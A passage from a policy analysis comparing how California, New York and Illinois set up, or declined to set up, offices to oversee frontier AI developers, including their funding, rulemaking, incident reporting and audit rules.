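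The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises lawmakers on the budget, and the state's Department of Finance estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. That is several times what GovOps expected the Division and the Board to cost, but the commission would have had far more to do. The analysts expected companies' payments to cover most of the commission's cost. They were uncertain whether California companies would respond by changing their research, development or investment decisions, which would affect tax revenue if it changed profits or employment.

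Oldham's text reserved the companies' payments for the commission but, unlike Proposition 24, did not expressly appropriate them, so lawmakers might have been able to withhold the money.

### Why the commission never reached the ballot

On February 4, the California Secretary of State (2026) cleared Oldham to collect signatures. He needed 546,651 within 180 days, or more than 3,000 a day, a pace that usually requires paid signature gatherers. He withdrew the measure about three weeks later, according to the memo *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* by the Secretary of State's initiative coordinator (Hackeling, 2026). Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* shows that the measure was not on the November ballot.

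Oldham was the measure's only official proponent, and his filing named no organization behind it. He had also filed a separate measure for a commission to oversee "public benefit AI companies," with a similar estimated cost. Because he withdrew the AI Safety Commission measure so early, its failure is almost no evidence of whether voters would have wanted such a commission.

### A register of AI auditors

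Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, introduced AB 1405 in 2025 to set basic standards for people who audit AI systems. Auditors would have had to enroll with GovOps before conducting an audit required by state law, and GovOps would have published information and taken complaints about them. California did not yet require independent audits of private companies' AI, so the bill would have prepared the profession for laws that might come later.

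GovOps estimated that this would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). GovOps had given the same range for the Division and the Board a year earlier. A website for auditors should have cost much less than an office that reviewed developers' filings and set compute thresholds, so at least one of these estimates was probably very rough.

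The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued that AI auditing was too new and lacked agreed standards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The advocacy group Oakland Privacy replied that companies would soon need qualified people to assess their AI systems, and that a register would help companies find them. Both arguments were reasonable. Registration could expose auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors would still need a reliable way to test whether a model was dangerous.

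The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in August 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Bauer-Kahan revived it the next year, and Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. GovOps must open the register by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct audits the law covers. GovOps can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors' fees will pay for the program, but only when lawmakers appropriate the money.

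### From a standards commission back to GovOps

On the same day, Newsom signed another bill on auditing, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that wants private organizations to check AI systems under state supervision. The 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

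McNerney then replaced this plan with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have chosen the private organizations. Under the proposal as of July 2026, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members: two from AI businesses and one each to represent academia, civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose, would have held the other seats.

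This commission would have written standards for auditors, including one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The Board of Frontier Models, by contrast, would have approved standards written by another agency. The commission could not have required companies to undergo audits.

The committee noted that support for outside testing had grown, even within the industry. It quoted a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests and the power to block a model's release. Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to drop the proposed Division, which would have had no power to block releases.

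SB 813 passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 13 with the commission still in it. The next version removed the commission and gave its remaining duties to GovOps, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A likely complication was a clause that would have transferred the commission's work to a proposed e-Safety Advisory Commission if another bill created that body. Lawmakers did create it, but as a purely advisory panel on children's internet use, so it would have been poorly suited to writing technical standards for AI auditors.

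By 2028, GovOps must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire one. A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31–7 and the final one 37–0. Removing the commission may have won some of these votes, though McNerney had also weakened other parts of the bill.

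GovOps has therefore gained a version of the power over auditors that the Assembly briefly gave the Division in June 2024. Unlike the 2024 amendments, the new laws do not guarantee that any frontier developer will use an auditor.

### AI experts for the Department of Justice

McNerney's SB 69 would have expanded an existing office instead of creating a new one. It would have required the Department of Justice to set up a team for AI law and policy, recruit or train technical staff, and report to the Legislature every year. The department wanted 28 positions, at a cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69* (2025). The department said it could not start without new money.

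No one on the two Assembly policy committees that considered the bill voted against it, and it was before the Appropriations Committee in August 2025. Twenty-eight people would have given the Attorney General much of the expertise the Division was supposed to provide, though they would also have worked on civil rights, criminal law and other subjects. For comparison, the department later requested eight positions for its work under SB 53.

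### The new body that lawmakers did create

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars online platforms from offering addictive features, such as video autoplay, to children under 16. The law also creates the seven-member e-Safety Advisory Commission. Its members are unpaid, and state agencies don't have to follow their advice, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026). The Governor appoints four members, and whoever appoints a member can remove them at any time.

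AB 1709 also lets the Attorney General change by regulation which platforms the law covers. A year earlier, lawmakers had removed a similar power over AI developers from SB 53. Newsom was evidently willing to sign a bill that created a new technology body and let its scope be adjusted, at least when the body had no power and the bill concerned children's safety.

### Did the ballot measure protect the privacy agency?

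The table compares the cases by how their supporters tried to create them, who would pay and what they would cover.

| Body or program | Route | Source of money | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Ballot measure | $10 million a year guaranteed from the General Fund, plus other revenue | Personal information, including its use in automated decisions | Created in 2020 |
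| AI Safety Commission | Ballot measure | AI companies | Five kinds of harm from frontier AI | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Register of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Legislation | Auditors' fees, if appropriated | Auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| AI Standards and Safety Commission (SB 813) | Legislation | Fees in an early version | Standards for AI audits | Replaced by duties for GovOps |
| AI team in the Department of Justice (SB 69) | Legislation | General Fund | The department's own expertise | Before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August 2025 |
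| e-Safety Advisory Commission (AB 1709) | Legislation | No appropriation | Advice on children's online safety | Created in September 2026 |

Proposition 24, the ballot measure, gave the privacy agency legal protection. California lawmakers need voters' approval to change an initiative unless the initiative says otherwise (Ballotpedia, 2025). Proposition 24 lets them amend it by majority vote, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. They could not abolish the agency or take away its guaranteed money without another statewide vote. By contrast, if Newsom had signed SB 1047, a later Legislature and governor could have abolished the Board with an ordinary bill or given it no budget.

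But nobody has seriously tested this protection. Lawmakers have generally wanted the agency to do more, and in 2023 they put it in charge of registering data brokers. An agency with that much support might have survived even if the Legislature had created it.

Privacy was also easier to regulate than frontier AI. When voters approved Proposition 24, businesses were already following the 2018 privacy law, the Attorney General had written the first regulations, and many companies had adapted to similar European rules. The new agency mostly had to enforce and extend a system that already worked. The Division would have been the first regulator of its kind in the country. Its critics disagreed about whether the dangers were real and whether anyone knew how to reduce them.

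Timing also helped because the privacy law itself came from a threatened ballot measure. Mactaggart had gathered enough signatures for an earlier initiative in 2018 and withdrew it when lawmakers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, so he could then ask voters to strengthen an existing law. Campaigners have tried to use AI initiatives as leverage too. LAist reported that OpenAI negotiated a compromise with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media after both proposed measures on AI and children. The group's founder, James Steyer, had filed an initiative that failed to qualify in July 2026.

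The initiative route therefore best explains the agency's secure budget, while the agency's subject and timing better explain why it has faced so little pressure to close. Neither advantage would transfer easily to frontier AI. An initiative campaign needs enough money to collect more than half a million signatures, and mistakes in a measure passed by voters are harder to correct. Oldham's measure, for example, would have required a new statewide vote before lawmakers could reduce the commission's authority, even if its system of comparing companies had worked badly.

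## How did New York come to create an office that California did not?

New York's office came out of December 2025 negotiations between Governor Kathy Hochul and the sponsors of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hochul wanted to replace most of their bill with the text of California's SB 53. The sponsors gave up some of their strictest rules but won several additions to that text, and the final deal included an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office registers large AI developers, receives incident reports, can write regulations and charges developers for its costs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and reportedly gave oversight to its emergency management agency.

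### The bill without an office

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which both houses passed on June 12, 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025). The bill relied on two existing bodies, the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, roughly New York's equivalent of Cal OES. Before releasing a model, a large developer would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol and send both bodies a copy, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

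Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to both bodies within 72 hours, and could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). In this form, the bill looked much like the final SB 1047 without its Board.

Law firms described the bill's checks on developers differently. Willkie mentioned an annual review of the safety protocol, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit, with a report to the homeland security agency. The final law does not require an audit.

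### What Hochul and the sponsors traded

The bill did not reach Hochul until December, and she had until December 20 to sign or veto it. A New York governor can sign a bill after legislators agree to change it the following year through what are called chapter amendments, and Hochul did this.

Governor Hochul's opening offer was nearly identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). An anonymous source complained in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that this would turn a law meant as a floor for AI regulation into a ceiling. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the Legislature's bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

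The talks stalled at first. The sponsors eventually kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The 72 hours start once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a rule that would have applied the law to companies based on their computing costs instead of their revenue, which would have covered well-funded companies with few sales.

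Gounardes cited the new office as another gain for the Legislature. City & State New York did not report who first suggested it. SB 53 has no such office, so the idea probably did not come from Hochul's opening text. But under SB 53, incident reports go to Cal OES, and any New York copy had to name a different agency, so Hochul's staff may have chosen DFS.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Gounardes introduced the agreed amendments in January, and Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendments repealed and replaced the text the Legislature had passed.

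MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that the office replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of developers' safety reports. As with SB 53, negotiations involving the governor's side ended with the reports going to an office under the governor, though this doesn't prove that either governor demanded the change.

California's lawmakers first proposed a new office, then removed it while keeping most of the duties on developers. New York's lawmakers started with strong duties on developers and no office, and later weakened the duties and added an office.

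### What the office can do

Under the final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), reports to its superintendent and is responsible for implementing the law. The office has no board. DFS calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

Large frontier developers, defined as in SB 53, must register by filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of companies that have filed.

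A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed this statement and paid its share of the costs. This requirement is closer to a license than anything in SB 1047. But the statement contains nothing about safety tests, and DIGIT has no power under the law to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours. New York copied SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. It also copied the four kinds of incident, so the Hugging Face hack would have been just as hard to classify under New York's law. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may share them with other government bodies.

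Large developers also send DIGIT quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, like those Cal OES receives, but they need DIGIT's agreement to change the schedule. Like Cal OES, DIGIT can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. A developer that follows the federal rule must send DIGIT a copy of each report, so New York doesn't lose information as California could under SB 53.

DIGIT can write the regulations needed to implement the law. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to submit their safety frameworks or provide more information after an incident. This could be its most important power. California would need new legislation to require reports of escapes in which nobody was hurt, but DIGIT could try to require them by regulation. A developer might then argue in court that the office had gone beyond the Legislature's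 definition of an incident. DIGIT can't change that definition or the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers.

Starting January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send the Governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. No California office has to review the whole law in this way, although DIGIT's first report is due a year later than California's.

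### Who pays, and who punishes

DFS divides the full cost of administering the law among the large developers in "pro rata shares." The law doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else, which could change what each company pays. Suppose the office costs $3 million a year and six companies register. Equal shares would be $500,000 each, but if the shares followed revenue, a company with half of the six companies' combined revenue would pay $1.5 million.

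Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes DFS's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. That is fair for the rulemaking, but DIGIT can impose penalties itself only when a company fails to register, files false information or doesn't pay its assessment. After a hearing, it can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, plus any unpaid assessment. A company that ignored registration for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

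The Attorney General handles everything else and can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to the same kinds of violation as those in SB 53. DIGIT must consider sending the Attorney General the incident reports and risk summaries it receives, but the Attorney General decides whether to sue.

### Getting ready for January

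Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at an AI security company. His background suits an office that will begin with registrations and filings, but DIGIT, like Cal OES, will also need technical experts to judge incident reports.

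DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit and was still hiring staff.

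Neither news report mentioned any proposed regulations. Hochul suggested in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI models, but that was not a formal proposal.

### DIGIT and the Frontier Model Division

The table applies the five-part test to DIGIT and to the Division as described in the July 2024 version of SB 1047, the last version before lawmakers removed the Division from the bill.

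| What a body needs | Frontier Model Division, July 2024 | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Never created | Its governing law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but DFS already runs the office |
| Leadership | A five-member Board, with three members chosen by the Governor | A deputy director, under the DFS superintendent |
| Rulemaking | Regulations on the compute thresholds, and safety guidance that developers had to consider | Regulations to implement the law, possibly with new reporting duties |
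| Money and staff | Developers' fees, if lawmakers appropriated them | Charges on large developers for the full cost; first full-time employee in September 2026 |
| Enforcement | Advice to the Attorney General | Penalties for registration and payment failures; the Attorney General sues over the rest |

Unlike California's proposed Division, DIGIT exists, and it has stronger funding and enforcement powers. But the Division would have had more influence over safety, because it would have issued guidance, reviewed developers' filings and controlled the compute thresholds. DIGIT receives safety frameworks only if it writes a regulation requiring them, and the law doesn't require it to judge whether they are adequate.

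DIGIT isn't independent of the governor either. Hochul appointed the acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, in October 2025, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. A governor who wanted the office to do little could choose a superintendent who agreed.

### Attempts to give DIGIT more power

Gounardes began trying to strengthen the office before the law had taken effect. In May 2026, he introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill went to a Senate committee.

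At the end of October, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a much larger change, called the RAISE Act 2.0. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that companies use for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. The bill would cover companies that had spent over $1 billion developing frontier models in three years, even if they had not released a product. This would restore some of the coverage the sponsors lost in December.

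Ben Snyder of Encode told StateScoop that examiners should have the same technical background as the companies' own researchers. He pointed out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. This is a good argument for examiners with legal powers, but a weaker one for limits on computing power, because DIGIT would need to know which training runs were dangerous before deciding what to restrict.

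Dean Ball predicted in 2024 that the Division's employees would look for reasons to expand their office. New York's office, DIGIT, has attracted proposals for more power, as Ball expected, but they came from legislators and an advocacy group, after a series of incidents and before DIGIT had enforced anything. So far there is little sign that its staff are behind them.

### Why New York accepted an office

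The best-documented explanation is the negotiation over the bill. Legislators had already passed a stricter version, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that Hochul's approval depended on their agreeing to amend it. They could not have claimed much of a victory by copying California's existing law. Bores said afterward that the deal showed SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." Creating an office let the sponsors add something visible without restoring the ban on unsafe releases.

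There is also good evidence that the same deal narrowed the duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main complaint about the Division was that it would write safety guidance, and developers had less to fear from an office that administered disclosure rules. Narrow duties may have made New York's office easier to accept, but they can't explain why the state wanted one, because California's SB 53 has nearly the same duties and no dedicated office.

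Industry funding probably helped too. The sponsors emphasized in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that fees on developers would pay for the office. This shows that they considered the funding a selling point, though not that it persuaded Hochul. California's Division would also have charged fees, but it was still not created.

The choice of DFS makes sense because the department already supervised private companies, whereas CDT mainly managed California's own technology. DFS had written cybersecurity regulations and built a unit to supervise virtual currency businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Harris to Depart* (2025). Asrow had led the virtual currency work. A 2026 budget proposal would also have required data brokers, another group of technology companies, to register with DFS, according to The Business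 Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026).

This explanation is a reconstruction, because the sponsors' announcement named DFS as the office's home without giving a reason. Another benefit of the location came up only later, when *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

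### Illinois: audits without a new office

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law and has similar disclosure and reporting rules. From 2028, it also requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). No other state requires such audits.

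The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, runs the reporting system, issues guidance and prepares yearly reports in consultation with the Attorney General, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, which was written before Pritzker signed the bill. Developers also file a statement of ownership with the administering agency, as in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

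| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, in DFS | Emergency management agency |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | None | Filed with DIGIT | Filed with the administering agency |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The law requires auditors to be independent and experienced and to have access to the material they need, but it appears to rely on those rules for much of their supervision. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. The final SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request one. If an Illinois developer redacts a serious finding, the state may have trouble discovering it, even though the developer must keep the full report while it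 deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.
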